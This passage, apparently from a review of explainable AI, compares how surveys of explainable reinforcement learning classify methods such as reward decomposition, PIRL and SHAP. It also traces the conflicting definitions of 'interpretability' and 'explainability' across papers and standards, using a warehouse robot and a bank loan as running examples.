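Of the 28 works, 15 are reactive and 13 are proactive. The reactive works divide into policy simplification, reward decomposition, and feature contribution with visual methods. The proactive works divide into causal models, explanations in terms of consequences, hierarchical policies (which break a task into subtasks), and relational reinforcement learning (which describes states as objects and the relations between them). Another column gives the form of the explanation, such as text, a diagram or a saliency map.

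The main division is less clear than the car example suggests. Krajna and colleagues define it by what an explanation is about, but they sort methods by whether producing the explanation uses information from one time step or several. The two criteria can classify the same method differently. For example, Krajna and colleagues call reward decomposition reactive, although the values it splits up are sums of future rewards. The last three attributes are limited in a different way because they describe the agent and its surroundings. "Deterministic" in the table means that the method explained a deterministic environment or policy, so a reader with a stochastic problem can't tell from it whether the method would fail there. A fuller form could include that information, and Krajna and colleagues recommend developing explainability fact sheets for reinforcement learning models.

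### Categories tied to the learning problem

Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the reinforcement learning problem that they explain. They considered only published work on single agents in which explainability or interpretability was a stated goal, and left out papers that explain only the environment. From the resulting 92 candidates, they chose a representative 49. An extended version of the survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024.

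The first of their three categories is feature importance, which covers the immediate context of a single action. It includes methods that learn a readable policy, convert an opaque policy into a readable one, or directly generate an explanation as a sentence or a saliency map. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small area of the agent's input image and measure how much the policy changes.

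The category called "learning process and MDP" covers past experience and the components of the decision process. One group of methods in it decomposes the reward. The designers split the reward into types $c$ that people can understand, and the agent learns a separate value for each type:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^\pi_c(s,a).$$

The robot's reward divides naturally into moves, deliveries and falls. The long way is worth −6 for moves, 10 for the delivery and 0 for falls, a total of 4. The short aisle is worth −2, 8 and −4, a total of 2. Compared with the short aisle, the long way loses 4 points on moves but gains 2 on deliveries and 4 on falls. The manager can see why the long way is better from these six numbers, but not from the two totals.

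Other methods in this category use a model of the environment or the training data. A method by Cruz and colleagues can explain a choice by comparing probabilities of success, such as 85% for the chosen action and 38% for the alternative. A method by Gottesman and colleagues finds the steps in the recorded data whose removal would most change the value estimates. For the robot, these might be a few falls on wet floors. If there were only two or three, the manager might reasonably ask for more data before trusting the policy.

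Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour. Some show a person a few well-chosen clips of the agent at work. Amir and Amir choose clips partly by the importance of a state,

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

which is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. At the junction this is 4 − 2 = 2. In a clear corridor, where the robot can only move on or wait for one turn, the difference is 1, so the junction has priority. Milani and colleagues warn that such measures favour extreme situations and don't show how the pieces of behaviour fit together. Other policy-level methods group similar states and draw the transitions between the groups as a graph. Others convert a network with memory into a small state machine. The agent then acts as if it followed the state machine, but its internal workings are different.

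These categories can help someone choose a method because they differ in what they require. Feature importance explains only individual actions. Explanations of the learning process generally need extra information or learning during training. A company that buys a finished robot can't usually get a decomposed reward, because the designers would have had to split the reward before training. Many policy-level explanations are available after training, but they are summaries and leave out detail.

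The survey's main table contains 46 works, of which 24 are on feature importance, 13 on the learning process and 9 on long-term behaviour. About half of the surveyed work therefore explains an agent's action in the same way as a classifier's label. On this basis, Milani and colleagues argue that researchers should make more use of rewards, causal models and long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning needs its own categories but object that the survey's three categories overlap.

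### Attributes from five other surveys

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) divides 19 studies into transparent algorithms and post-hoc explanations, much as a general survey would. Its contribution is the further details it records for each study, which include the task, the training algorithm, the format of the explanation, the intended audience, and whether the agent observes the complete state. Incomplete observation can severely limit an explanation. If the robot had no sensor for wet floors, no list of important features could include the wet floor, even if the robot had learned from experience to avoid that aisle. The audience matters too, since an engineer may want the decomposed values while a visitor to the warehouse needs one sentence.

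*A Survey On Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Glanois and colleagues, covers 119 studies and concentrates on intrinsic models. It uses "interpretability" for a property of a model and "explainability" for a post-hoc operation that uses a stand-in. Its scheme classifies interpretability by whether it is found in the inputs, in the model of transitions and rewards, or in the decision-making. The label "intrinsic" alone does not make these distinctions. A small decision tree is easy to read if it tests "is the floor wet?" but not if it tests numbers produced by an opaque image network. A learned transition model that gives a one-in-five chance of falling on a wet floor would be understandable even if the policy were a large network.

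Dazeley and colleagues (2021) based their categories on Böhm and Pfister's psychological model of how lay people explain behaviour. The model has seven categories, including goals, expectations and dispositions. For example, "It is a cautious robot" explains behaviour by disposition. The framework is more useful for finding gaps than for sorting existing work. Qing and colleagues call it clear and rigorous, but observe that a much simpler version is enough to represent current methods, which mostly concern perceptions and the causes of actions. Dazeley and colleagues themselves used a simplified version, with only perception and action, to categorise existing methods.

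Qing and colleagues divide methods by four components: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. To prevent overlaps, they put each method in one category, based on its main objective and implementation details. They also cover methods in which people contribute knowledge to the training, for example by annotating recorded behaviour or giving commands. They say other surveys neglect these methods. They call the four components "targets", but the component a method works on is not always what a user wants explained. For example, the decomposed reward above belongs under "reward", although the manager asked about an action.

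Bekkemoen's survey is the most systematic of the five. Bekkemoen searched five databases, mostly for work from 2017 to mid-2022, and followed citations to reach 189 studies. The scheme divides methods that others call intrinsic or post-hoc into three groups. The first has 18 studies of interpretable agents, which are simple in form, the second has 61 that modify the system before training so that it can provide explanations, and the third has 112 that leave the trained agent unchanged. Some studies are in more than one group. Unlike most authors, Bekkemoen calls only the second group "intrinsic". A company with a finished robot can use only methods from the third group unless it retrains the robot. Bekkemoen also records which of six questions each kind of method can answer: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do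 in another situation, and how to get it to act differently. Further labels show whether an explanation includes consequences or draws on the transition or reward function. Two answers to the same "why" question, such as "because the floor is wet" and "because the robot would probably have fallen", can therefore be labeled differently.

### What a method explains and how it does so

Saulières sorts methods by what they explain ("What?") and how they provide the explanation ("How?"). A method can explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. The survey covers more than 250 papers, found through 12 earlier surveys, the papers cited in that literature, and keyword searches on Google Scholar. Saulières did not use citation counts to select papers. The cutoff year was 2024, so the most recent work on agents built from language models is missing.

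The policy is the target of 176 works. In 88 of them, the policy takes a readable form, such as a tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. Another 49 make the decision process readable, for example by describing a camera image as a set of objects or by writing the reward function as a tree. There are also 29 works that summarise the policy and 10 that provide tools for visual analysis. Only 13 works explain sequences. Six of these compare what happened with an alternative sequence, four find the most important steps, and three make the decision process readable. Single actions are the target of 90 works, including 54 on feature importance and 31 on expected outcomes. (The three totals add up to more than the number of papers because some papers appear under several headings.)

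A readable policy also explains each action, so it could belong under two targets. Saulières puts it under "policy", because the policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it. Milani and colleagues put such methods under feature importance. Saulières's rule is easy to apply, but a reader who wants explanations of single actions must also look under policies.

Saulières places the familiar attributes of timing and applicability under "How?" and also applies timing to the decision process. A method is intrinsic if it uses an MDP designed to be readable, and post-hoc if it turns an unreadable MDP into a readable one. The scheme keeps every general attribute, but none of them determines what a method explains.

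Saulières attributes the small number of works on sequences to the influence of classifiers, for which researchers explain either one decision or the whole model. This is plausible, since "local" and "global" leave no obvious place for a sequence such as a forty-move delivery. The sorting rule also contributes to the imbalance. Thirteen of the works that summarise a policy do so by showing people sequences of states and actions, but Saulières counts them under "policy" because the sequences illustrate the agent's general behaviour. The figure of 13 for works on sequences therefore counts those that explain a given sequence, and is a poor measure of how often researchers use sequences in explanations.

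Saulières's total of 250 papers includes some that Milani and colleagues and Bekkemoen would have excluded. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies, only 12 focus on making the policy interpretable. Saulières includes the other eight because their structure may help with explanation. Saulières counts 238 papers as directly within explainable reinforcement learning, which is a fairer number to compare with Bekkemoen's 189 than the full 250.

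### Finding methods that share a target or a means

The table shows the main use of each scheme. Dashes mark surveys without a readily available count of methods.

| Scheme | Works | Question a reader can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 15 | Does the method explain one action or the whole policy, and does it need a model that is simple by construction? |
| Heuillet and colleagues | 19 | Who is the explanation for, and what kind of agent did the study use? |
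| Dazeley and colleagues | – | What kind of cause does the explanation give? |
| Krajna and colleagues | 28 | Does the explanation include later consequences, and did the study involve chance or several agents? |
| Glanois and colleagues | 119 | Which part can a person read: the inputs, the model of the environment or the decision rule? |
| Milani and colleagues | 49 | Does the explanation concern the immediate context, the learning process or long-term behaviour? |
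| Qing and colleagues | – | Which component does the method make understandable? |
| Bekkemoen | 189 | Does the method work on an agent that is already trained, and which of six questions does it answer? |
| Saulières | over 250 | What does the method explain, and by what means? |

Separating the target from the means allows two kinds of search. Suppose the manager still wants to know why the robot went the long way. The target is a single action, and Saulières's survey lists several means of explaining it. Thirteen works use SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for an output among the input features by approximating Shapley values. It would probably give most of the credit to the wet floor. Ten works explain an action by its reward, most of them by decomposing it, which would show the 4 points saved on falls. Four use the probability of reaching a certain kind of state, such as a completed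 delivery, which would be 100% by the long way and 80% by the short aisle. These methods are alternatives for the same task, but a survey sorted by technique would put them in different categories.

A reader can also compare different targets for the same means. Besides the 13 works that use SHAP to explain actions, Saulières lists six that use it to explain policies. These six typically calculate each feature's importance in every state of one or many episodes and plot the results. For the robot, the plot might show that the wet floor matters a lot at junctions and hardly at all elsewhere. An engineer who already uses SHAP to explain single actions could produce this plot with little new software.

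Counterfactual explanations can also target either a single action or a sequence. For a single action, the counterfactual is an alternative state, such as the same junction with a dry floor, in which the robot would have entered the short aisle. Five works take this approach. For a sequence, it is an alternative course of events. Suppose the forty-move delivery ended with the detour round the wet aisle. Taking the short aisle at the last junction would have cut the delivery to 36 moves, but the risk of a fall would have lowered the expected total reward from −30 to −32. This comparison shows the manager that the detour was worthwhile and added only 4 of the 40 moves. A counterfactual state could not show this because it concerns only one choice.

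Milani and colleagues propose two sorts of benchmark for explainable reinforcement learning. One compares explanations of a single type, such as decision trees, in the same set of environments, so researchers who build it need to find methods with the same means. The other accepts explanations of any type and scores how well they serve a given purpose, so its builders need to find methods with the same target. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers compared the explainability of their method with that of others in the field.

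Saulières's scheme is easier to search by target than by means, because it is a tree that divides by target first and uses different headings for the means in each branch. SHAP, for example, appears under "policy summary" in one branch and under "feature importance" in another. An attribute scheme with one shared list of means would let readers search by either target or means, and show which combinations have no works. For example, Saulières lists no work that uses SHAP to explain a sequence. This could be a gap in the research, but works that apply SHAP along an episode are listed under "policy", so a reader would have to check those before concluding that nobody had tried it.

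## Inconsistent terms and how they are reconciled

Readers who search several surveys for methods with the same target or means also need to know what each survey calls them. They can miss a match if two surveys use different names for one category, or see a false match if the surveys use one word in different senses. False matches are harder to notice because readers have no reason to look up the definition of a familiar word.

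### Different names for one category

Speith matched up the category headings in five of the eleven papers he reviewed: those by Angelov and colleagues, Arrieta and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller. The table condenses his comparison. A dash means the paper has no comparable heading.

| Angelov and colleagues | Arrieta and colleagues; Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
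|---|---|---|---|
| feature-oriented methods | feature relevance explanation | feature importance methods | explaining with local perturbations, among others |
| surrogate models | explanation by simplification | – | explaining with surrogates |
| – | explanation by example | example-based methods | – |
| local pixel-based methods | visual explanation; local explanation | – | – |

Speith thinks a competent speaker of English can easily see that "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" belong together. The names for surrogate models are more misleading. A surrogate leaves the original model as it is, but "explanation by simplification" sounds like a change to the original. A newcomer could easily look under "simplification" for methods that do change the original, which Arrieta and colleagues list separately as "architecture modification".

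These synonyms account for part of the confusion about LIME. Two of the three headings it is placed under, "surrogate model" and "explanation by simplification", mean the same category, so the surveys disagree less than they seem to. The third, "feature importance", is a different category. Surveys also classify some methods differently even when they use the same headings.

Speith's table is only partly reliable for matching one survey's categories to another's, because many of the matches are loose. Angelov's "local pixel-based methods" covers parts of two categories in the next column. Samek and Müller's "explaining with local perturbations" is only one way of finding out which features matter, so a reader who looked only under that heading in their paper would miss gradient-based saliency maps, which belong under "leveraging structure". The table also omits every heading that appears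 in only one paper, such as Angelov's "concept models".

Speith also criticizes the term "transparent model design", a common name for building intrinsic models, because many authors treat "transparent" as if it meant "understandable". A large network is transparent in one sense if its owner publishes every weight, but nobody could follow its decisions by reading the weights.

### One word with several meanings

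The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" cause the most confusion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats them as opposites. Interpretable models are designed so that people can understand them, whereas people try to explain black boxes, which are models whose workings they can't follow. Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and thinks explaining black boxes will perpetuate bad practice. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but other authors define the terms differently.

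The last column of the table applies each definition of interpretability to the bank's large network after LIME has produced the three weights for the refused applicant.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Is the network with LIME interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | the ability to extract explanations and present them so that lay people can predict the model's behaviour | no separate definition | yes, if the weights help the applicant predict its decisions |
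| Krajna and colleagues | being able to explain what happens "behind the curtain"; also, presenting results in terms people understand | technical understanding of how inputs lead to outputs | no by one wording, yes by the other |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | people can get an explanation of how the model decides, and can understand its purpose | making the reasoning, the model or the evidence accessible so that people can understand it | arguably, if she also knows what the network is for |
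| Rudin | a property of models that people can understand by design | explaining a black box | no |
| Afroogh and colleagues | developers and domain experts can directly understand the model's internal decision process | describing a black box with a second, approximate model or with importance scores | no |

A reader can't compare one survey's count of "interpretable" methods with another's without checking both definitions. Krajna and colleagues make this difficult by giving two definitions within a few sentences, their own and one from earlier work.

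Sources sometimes give nearly the same definition for different words. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) collects definitions from twelve sources, only two of which define both "interpretation" and "explanation". Under "interpretation", it lists Biran and Cotton's definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, while Dam and colleagues' definition, the degree to which a human observer can understand the reasons behind a decision, is listed under "explanation". Other sources define an explanation as an attempt to tell someone about causes, as a simpler model, or as a collection of features.

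The newest papers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a stand-in model matched the original completely, the original would be understandable and therefore no longer a black box. An "explanation" in their sense is therefore always unfaithful to the model or of unknown faithfulness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for analysing tissue images, instead defines explainability as faithful evidence that accompanies a model's output. A perfectly faithful explanation would be ideal under this definition, but Afroogh and colleagues' definition rules it out.

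The two papers also use "interpretable" differently. Innani and colleagues call a complex network interpretable if a pathologist can directly check its output, such as outlines of cell nuclei. Afroogh and colleagues would still consider that network a black box because its workings are hidden.

### Causes of the confusion, and an interview study

Puiutta and Veith suggest two causes of inconsistent terms. Authors may pick different words for the same idea because no official definition exists, or they may see a real difference between the words but never explain it. A list of synonyms would be enough in the first case, but in the second it would erase a distinction that somebody intended. Puiutta and Veith don't say which cause is more common.

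For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how they differ. They had contacted 94 experts on explaining models that process language, of whom 14 expressed interest, and they reached 15 participants with the help of a referral. They held the interviews over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. The paper's list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere the paper gives the split as nine and six.

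Ten of the 15 tied interpretability to a model's internals, meaning an understanding of the model itself, whatever it outputs in a particular case. Ten also said that explainability concerns the model's outputs and decisions, regardless of its inner workings. Yet seven called the terms interchangeable. Since seven and ten add up to 17, at least two people called the terms interchangeable and still tied interpretability to the internals. Both of Puiutta and Veith's causes therefore seem to apply, sometimes to the same person.

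The majority's distinction also differs from Rudin's. The interviewees were separating two pairs of attributes, local from global and outputs from internals, while Rudin separates intrinsic from post-hoc. For example, the applicant's path through the bank's small decision tree explains a single decision, so most interviewees would presumably file it under explainability, but Rudin would call the tree interpretable.

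Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers did, but with only five or six researchers in the sample, this is only weak evidence. The whole sample is small and covers only language processing, and they warn against generalising from it. They also sent out the questions beforehand, so the answers are probably more careful than everyday usage, which makes the disagreement over terms more striking.

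Most interviewees wanted common definitions. One from industry argued that clear definitions help people properly build tools that can affect customers' lives. Several also said ambiguous terms were one obstacle to using explanation methods at work.

### Separate words for the process and its result

Palacio and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the word "explanation" itself, which can mean an activity or what the activity produces. The *XAI Handbook* keeps four things apart:

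- The explanandum is the thing to be explained. It has to be a plain fact about the model, such as a weight, a gradient or an output, so that the definitions don't go round in circles.
- The explanation is the process of describing such facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them.
- The explanans is what the process produces.
- Interpretation is the assignment of meaning to that product. It requires an agreement on how to read it, for example on which colours of a heat map stand for high values.

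For the refused applicant, the explanandum is the network's predicted probability of 0.85. The explanation is LIME's procedure of altering her case and fitting a simple model, and the explanans is the list of weights, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10. To interpret 0.45 correctly, a clerk has to know that it is the fall in the predicted probability when "high debt" is switched off. A clerk who told her to repay 45% of her debts would be misinterpreting a correct explanans.

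The vocabulary also shows why some category headings clash. "Explanation by simplification" and "surrogate model" describe the same procedure, but the first names the process and the second names its product. "Visual" describes the explanans, while "local" describes the explanandum, specifically how much of the model's behaviour needs explaining. Speith traces the problem to English, where many nouns ending in "-ion" can refer to either a process or a product.

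*Unifying VXAI*, the 2025 review of ways to evaluate explanations, adopts these terms. In its example, the explanandum is an image classifier's decision, the explanation is Grad-CAM (an algorithm that uses gradients to find influential regions of an image), and the explanans is the resulting heat map. Separating these terms is useful for evaluation. If a heat map highlights an odd part of the image, the classifier may be relying on the wrong thing, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented a sound classifier. Someone who calls both the algorithm and the heat map "the explanation" can easily overlook the second possibility.

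Even this review still uses some terms in their older senses. Before the definitions appear, it refers to "conflicting explanations" from different algorithms, which can only mean the algorithms' outputs. It also describes models as losing "interpretability", although the *Handbook* reserves "interpretation" for something a person does.

### Unified terms for systems that explain themselves

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) starts from software engineering and aims for definitions that could support a formal standard. It compares and merges earlier definitions of explanations and explainable systems. It defines an explanation $E$ as a piece of information that helps a representative $R$ of a target group $G$ understand an explanandum $X$, in a context $C$ and with a goal $\theta$. This makes an explanation a product, whereas the *Handbook* treats it as a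 process.

Their main addition is to separate the system that explains, $S_E$, from the system that needs explaining, $S_X$. Suppose a smart coffee machine ignores an order because it is cleaning itself, and a phone app later tells the customer why. The app is $S_E$ and the machine is $S_X$. A system is self-explainable only if $S_E = S_X$. This distinction identifies which system supplies an explanation, which the timing attribute doesn't do. LIME, for example, is a separate program even if the bank installs it beside the network.

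Leue and colleagues also give "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" new meanings. If $t_E$ is the time of the explanation and $t_X$ the time of the event, an explanation is ante-hoc when $t_E < t_X$ and post-hoc when $t_E > t_X$. In XAI surveys, the same words separate intrinsic models from procedures applied after training. The two usages can give opposite answers:

| Case | In most XAI surveys | For Leue and colleagues |
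|---|---|---|
| The bank shows the applicant her path through the small tree after refusing her | ante-hoc | post-hoc |
| A procedure applied to the warehouse robot's trained network announces a detour, with a reason, before the robot turns | post-hoc | ante-hoc |

A proposal to unify the terms has thus added another ambiguity to one of the most common attributes.

In a later version of the definition, Leue and colleagues require the information to be provably correct and to measurably improve understanding. They concede that something can be an explanation without meeting these requirements, but they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. A survey that used the stricter wording could not count LIME as an explanation method, because LIME's weights are an approximation and usually can't be proved correct. Its readers would also have no ordinary way to say that an explanation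 was false. Leue and colleagues tested their scheme on two imagined scenarios at a road junction, without any users.

### Definitions from the standards bodies

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published a general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, through their joint committee on AI in 2022. ISO/IEC (2022) lists comparison as one reason for standard terms, since shared concepts and categories let people classify competing products and choose among them. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand.

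The same committee's later specification on the subject, TS 6254, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and attributes it to the many communities involved (ISO/IEC, 2025). It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. Puiutta and Veith had earlier proposed a different word, "interpretability", for much the same purpose, after comparing the dictionary entries for "explain" and "interpret".

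TS 6254 also has a new definition, under which an AI system is explainable if it allows "a given human audience" to understand why it behaves as it does. The bank's small tree fits this wording better than the 2022 wording, because the tree doesn't express anything by itself, but a clerk can read it and see the reasons for a refusal. The new wording also makes explainability relative to an audience, so LIME's weights might make the network explainable to the bank's engineers but not to the applicant.

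A draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March, six months before publication, splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system that lets programs obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box is one whose decision process people can't read from its structure. A small decision tree offered as an online service that returns only decisions is closed but not opaque, while a large network that anyone can download is opaque but not closed. The difference matters when choosing a method, because LIME can explain a closed box, while a gradient-based saliency map needs access to the model.

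The draft also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation expresses either one in a way that people can understand.

### One sentence under two vocabularies

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because her debts exceed 40% of her income, and she complains that the explanation was wrong. She could mean several things.

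The bank can use the *Handbook*'s terms to look for the step that failed. LIME may have drawn an unlucky sample of altered cases, which is a fault in the explanation and calls for a larger sample. The software may have printed the weights beside the wrong features, in which case the procedure ran properly but the explanans is wrong, and the software needs repair. Or the clerk may have misread a correct list, which is a fault in the interpretation and calls for better training.

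ISO/IEC's draft terms distinguish a rationale from a justification. Suppose a bank says it rejected an applicant because of her debts, when its network relied mainly on her short time in the job. Suppose also that the bank's written policy rules out anyone with debts above 40% of income. The bank's statement is then false as a rationale but true as a justification, and the applicant and the bank could argue without noticing that they are talking about different things. The *Handbook* has no terms for this difference. The draft also separates an explanation from a person's interpretation of it, but has no special term for the procedure that produced the explanation.

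### Shared definitions or local ones

Palacio and colleagues argue for fixed definitions by pointing to research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that cause a model to make errors. Researchers proposed many defences without agreeing on what counted as an attack or what an attacker could do, and others soon showed that many were ineffective. Palacio and colleagues fear the same for XAI, where methods that solve different problems are treated as competitors under one name. They also see a legal risk, because vague wording about a "right to an explanation" could let companies avoid the obligation to explain.

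The comparison with research on adversarial attacks supports a weaker conclusion than the one Palacio and colleagues draw. They report that researchers in that field tried to state explicitly what an attacker can do and how small a change must be. Each paper can state its own assumptions of this kind, and they can differ between papers. The field's problem was unstated assumptions, which a definition within each paper would also have exposed.

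Afroogh and colleagues provide a glossary of provisional definitions for their own paper and say that they aren't trying to settle the field's disputes. Innani and colleagues define seven terms for a single branch of medicine, so they can be more specific than a general glossary. They give each term a question, an example and a way to evaluate it. The question for "causal validity" is whether hiding the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and for "causability" it is whether the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding.

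What counts as an explanation also depends on what the audience already knows, so no fixed definition can specify it in advance. Krajna and colleagues, drawing on work by Halpern, give the example of a man with lung disease who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the particles do to the lungs, while someone who already knows about the particles needs only the address.

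When each paper defines its own terms, readers have to translate between them, and readers of a survey of 250 papers could have to reconcile 250 glossaries. A definition can also assume a disputed conclusion. Afroogh and colleagues define XAI explanations as never known to be faithful, so a reader who accepts their glossary has already accepted part of their case against the field. Leue and colleagues' original definition offers a compromise, since its wording is fixed but each author still has to specify the audience, the context and the goal.

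Readers comparing methods can often avoid the disputed words "explainable" and "interpretable". If a survey defines its attributes, describing LIME as "post-hoc, local, usable on any model" is more precise than using either word. The word "interpretability" matters more when a survey uses it to decide which methods to include. *A Survey On Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, for example, concentrates on intrinsic models, so it is a poor place to look for post-hoc methods.

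### Whether anyone adopts a proposed vocabulary

The clearest case of adoption is *Unifying VXAI*, which explicitly follows the *XAI Handbook*. But both come from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Lucieri and Dengel co-wrote both, so this is weak evidence of adoption in the wider field.

ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, noted that many people use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. It adopted the 2022 ISO/IEC definition of "explainability" within months of its publication, for the sake of "interoperability and alignment". ISO/IEC then replaced that definition in TS 6254, so a company that writes its documents to match "the ISO definition" now has to say which one it means.

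Rudin's distinction seems to have spread further than any of these vocabularies. Krajna and colleagues report that two later surveys use it, including the survey of interpretable reinforcement learning, and Afroogh and colleagues' glossary makes nearly the same distinction. Rudin drew it as part of an argument about which models people should build, so authors who join that debate have more reason to distinguish the two words than a glossary alone would give them.

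None of this has produced common usage. Nearly half of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed still treated the two main terms as interchangeable, although the interviews began more than two years after the *Handbook* and more than a year after ISO/IEC 22989. A better test would be to count how many later papers use a proposed term as defined, since a paper can cite a vocabulary without following it.

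## How the same method is classified in different surveys

Agreed definitions would remove only some of the differences between surveys, because authors also have to decide where each method belongs. When two surveys classify the same method differently, their authors may be using different words for the same category or describing different properties of the method. Some methods also produce more than one kind of explanation, and each author may have based the classification on a different kind. If none of this explains the conflict, the authors disagree about the method itself, and at least one of them is wrong.

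A crosswalk, a table that matches one taxonomy's categories with another's, helps to tell these cases apart. The one below shows how five surveys of explainable reinforcement learning classify five explanation methods. PIRL writes an agent's policy as a short program. Reward decomposition splits the agent's estimates of future reward into parts. Shu and colleagues train an agent that divides its task into named subtasks, Madumal and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects, and Hein and colleagues evolve an equation that serves as the policy. A dash means the survey does not list the method.

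| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Krajna and colleagues | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL | intrinsic, global | intrinsic, global | feature importance: converted policy | agent model: self-explainable policy | policy: surrogate program |
| Reward decomposition | post-hoc, global | post-hoc, local | learning process and MDP: decomposed reward | reward: decomposition | single action: expected reward |
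| Named subtasks (Shu) | intrinsic, local | intrinsic, local | – | task: top-down division | policy: understandable by form |
| Causal diagram (Madumal) | post-hoc, local | post-hoc, local | learning process and MDP: model of the domain | agent model: generated explanation | single action: expected state |
| Evolved equation (Hein) | post-hoc, global | – | feature importance: policy learned in readable form | agent model: self-explainable policy | policy: understandable by form |

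The first two surveys use the same two attributes, so a reader can compare their columns directly, and they differ in only one cell. The other three use their own attributes, so a difference between their columns is not necessarily a disagreement.

### A program that imitates a network

PIRL comes from Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted policies in a small programming language that people can read and that software can check for errors. For the warehouse robot, such a policy might be "if the floor ahead is wet, go the long way; otherwise take the short aisle". Searching directly for the program that earns the most reward is difficult, because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour abruptly. PIRL therefore trains a neural network on the task first, and then searches for a program that behaves as much like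 the network as possible. In simplified form, it looks for

$$\hat{p} = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_{s \in H} d\bigl(p(s), \pi(s)\bigr).$$

Here $\pi$ is the network's policy, $H$ is a selection of states, and $d$ measures how far the program's action is from the network's. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of allowed programs, which the designers restrict with a template called a sketch.

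The surveys don't dispute these steps, but they classify PIRL differently. Three call it intrinsic (Qing and colleagues' term is "self-explainable"), while Milani and colleagues call the program a converted policy and Saulières calls it a surrogate. "Intrinsic" describes the finished program, which can be read directly, whereas the other two labels describe how PIRL produces it, by imitating a network. Milani and colleagues nearly state both, describing their converted-policy group as producing an intrinsically interpretable policy through post-hoc conversion.

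Which label is more useful depends on what controls the agent afterwards. Suppose the program and the network choose different actions in 3 of 100 states. If the program takes control, it correctly explains the agent's actions in all 100 states, although the agent acts differently than it would have under the network in three of them. If the network keeps control and the program is used only as an explanation, the explanation is wrong in those three states.

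Verma and colleagues tested the program as a driver in a car-racing simulator. According to Puiutta and Veith, the network set faster lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks not used in training. If the program's purpose had been to explain the network, its smoother steering would have counted as an error. "Intrinsic" therefore suits the way Verma and colleagues used PIRL. The survey could remove the conflict by adding an attribute for whether the readable model makes the decisions, and it could still record separately that the model began as an imitation.

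Puiutta and Veith list PIRL as intrinsic and the soft decision trees of Coppens and colleagues as post-hoc, although both methods create a second, simpler policy from a trained network. This placement is harder to defend because they define a post-hoc explanation as one that comes from analysing a trained model and creating a second, simpler one. Krajna and colleagues give both methods the same timing labels, but in their text they group policies in domain-specific programming languages with policies distilled from a trained one. PIRL's procedure resembles that of the distilled policies.

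Qing and colleagues classify both VIPER, which copies a network's policy into a decision tree, and PIRL as self-explainable, whereas Saulières classifies both as surrogates. The two surveys disagree, but each is more consistent than a survey that puts similar methods in different categories. A reader can therefore translate between them with a single rule, which does not work for a less consistent survey.

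A survey's classification rule also affects how many methods fall into each category. Saulières counts 54 policies that are readable by design and 34 surrogates. Many of the 34 would have counted as readable by design if Saulières had sorted by the finished product, as Qing and colleagues do, so the totals may not show which approach researchers prefer.

Qing and colleagues report that in 2019 Verma and colleagues judged PIRL's original search highly suboptimal and replaced it with one that combines neural and programmatic policies. Saulières describes this successor as repeatedly improving a network and projecting the result back into the space of programs. This method has no single point at which training ends and imitation begins, so it can't be clearly classified as "before training" or "after training."

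### Reward decomposition before and after training

Reward decomposition began as a way to speed up learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces it to work by van Seijen and colleagues in 2017. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed using the separate values for each reward component as explanations.

Reward decomposition requires designers to define the reward components before training, and Milani and colleagues conclude that its explanations cannot be generated post-hoc. Puiutta and Veith nevertheless label the method post-hoc, as do Krajna and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) classifies it as a transparent model. The paper also puts surrogate models in that group, although Puiutta and Veith give surrogates as an example of post-hoc explanation.

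"Post-hoc" can describe when an explanation appears or whether it can be added to an agent that has already finished training. The two senses usually agree, but they differ for reward decomposition. It is post-hoc in the first sense because the chart of values for a particular action appears only once the trained agent is in a particular state. But unlike LIME, it can't be added to a trained agent without training again, so it doesn't meet the second sense. It is also not post-hoc under Puiutta and Veith's definition, because it creates no second, simpler model.

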